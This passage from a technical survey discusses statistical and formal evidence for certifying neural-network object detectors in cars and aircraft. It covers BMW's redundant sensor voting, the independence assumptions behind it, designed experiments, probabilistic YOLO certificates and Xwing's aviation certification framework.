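The last option is to keep the most accurate network and support it with data. In BMW's framework, redundancy makes this feasible. In one example, engineers record 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, in which the three sensor channels miss 0, 1 and 2 people. If the channels fail independently, the voting system has an estimated failure rate of 0.0011%. Testing the whole system to demonstrate the same rate would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure.

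The saving depends heavily on the channels failing independently. If two channels fail together in one encounter in 1,000, the failure rate is at least 0.1%, about 90 times the estimate. Werling and colleagues warn that radar and lidar can both perform poorly on stationary objects. They train the channels on separate datasets and model the remaining shared causes of failure.

Designed experiments can also find the effects of physical conditions, such as the angle of another car, that proofs about brightness or independent pixel changes do not cover. In a simulated example, engineers vary the position and angle of a stopped car, the speed of their own car and the rain. When they change one factor at a time, they run 100 trials without finding the effect of the angle, because it only matters at higher speeds. They find it in 96 trials by testing all 16 combinations.

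Statistical evidence also has a weakness: it describes the conditions in the sample, so it provides little information about deliberate attacks or very rare inputs. The probabilistic YOLO certificates of Liu and colleagues partly address this. Their method estimates the range of the network's outputs from random perturbations, then formally verifies the box filter over that range. It can be used on detectors that were not trained for verification.

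### Evidence from aviation

The proof rates of the runway detectors described earlier are weak evidence about road scenes. A runway has a known shape and usually appears alone, while a road scene can contain dozens of people and vehicles that hide one another.

Aviation companies have also turned to statistics. Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023), in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, describe an approach from Xwing, a developer of autonomous aircraft, to certifying a network that detects other planes. Every line of aircraft software must normally be linked to a requirement, which is impossible for trained weights. They propose testing the network on a separate certification dataset, preferably collected by an independent party. They consider formal methods hard to use here because they scale poorly and because engineers cannot write down a property such as "performs well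 in any weather".

A carmaker has more reason than an aircraft maker to accept a loss of accuracy in exchange for protection against patches, because anyone can put a sticker on a street sign. Gariel and colleagues reason that nobody can systematically alter large parts of the image that a plane's camera sees in open airspace, but this argument does not apply to cars.
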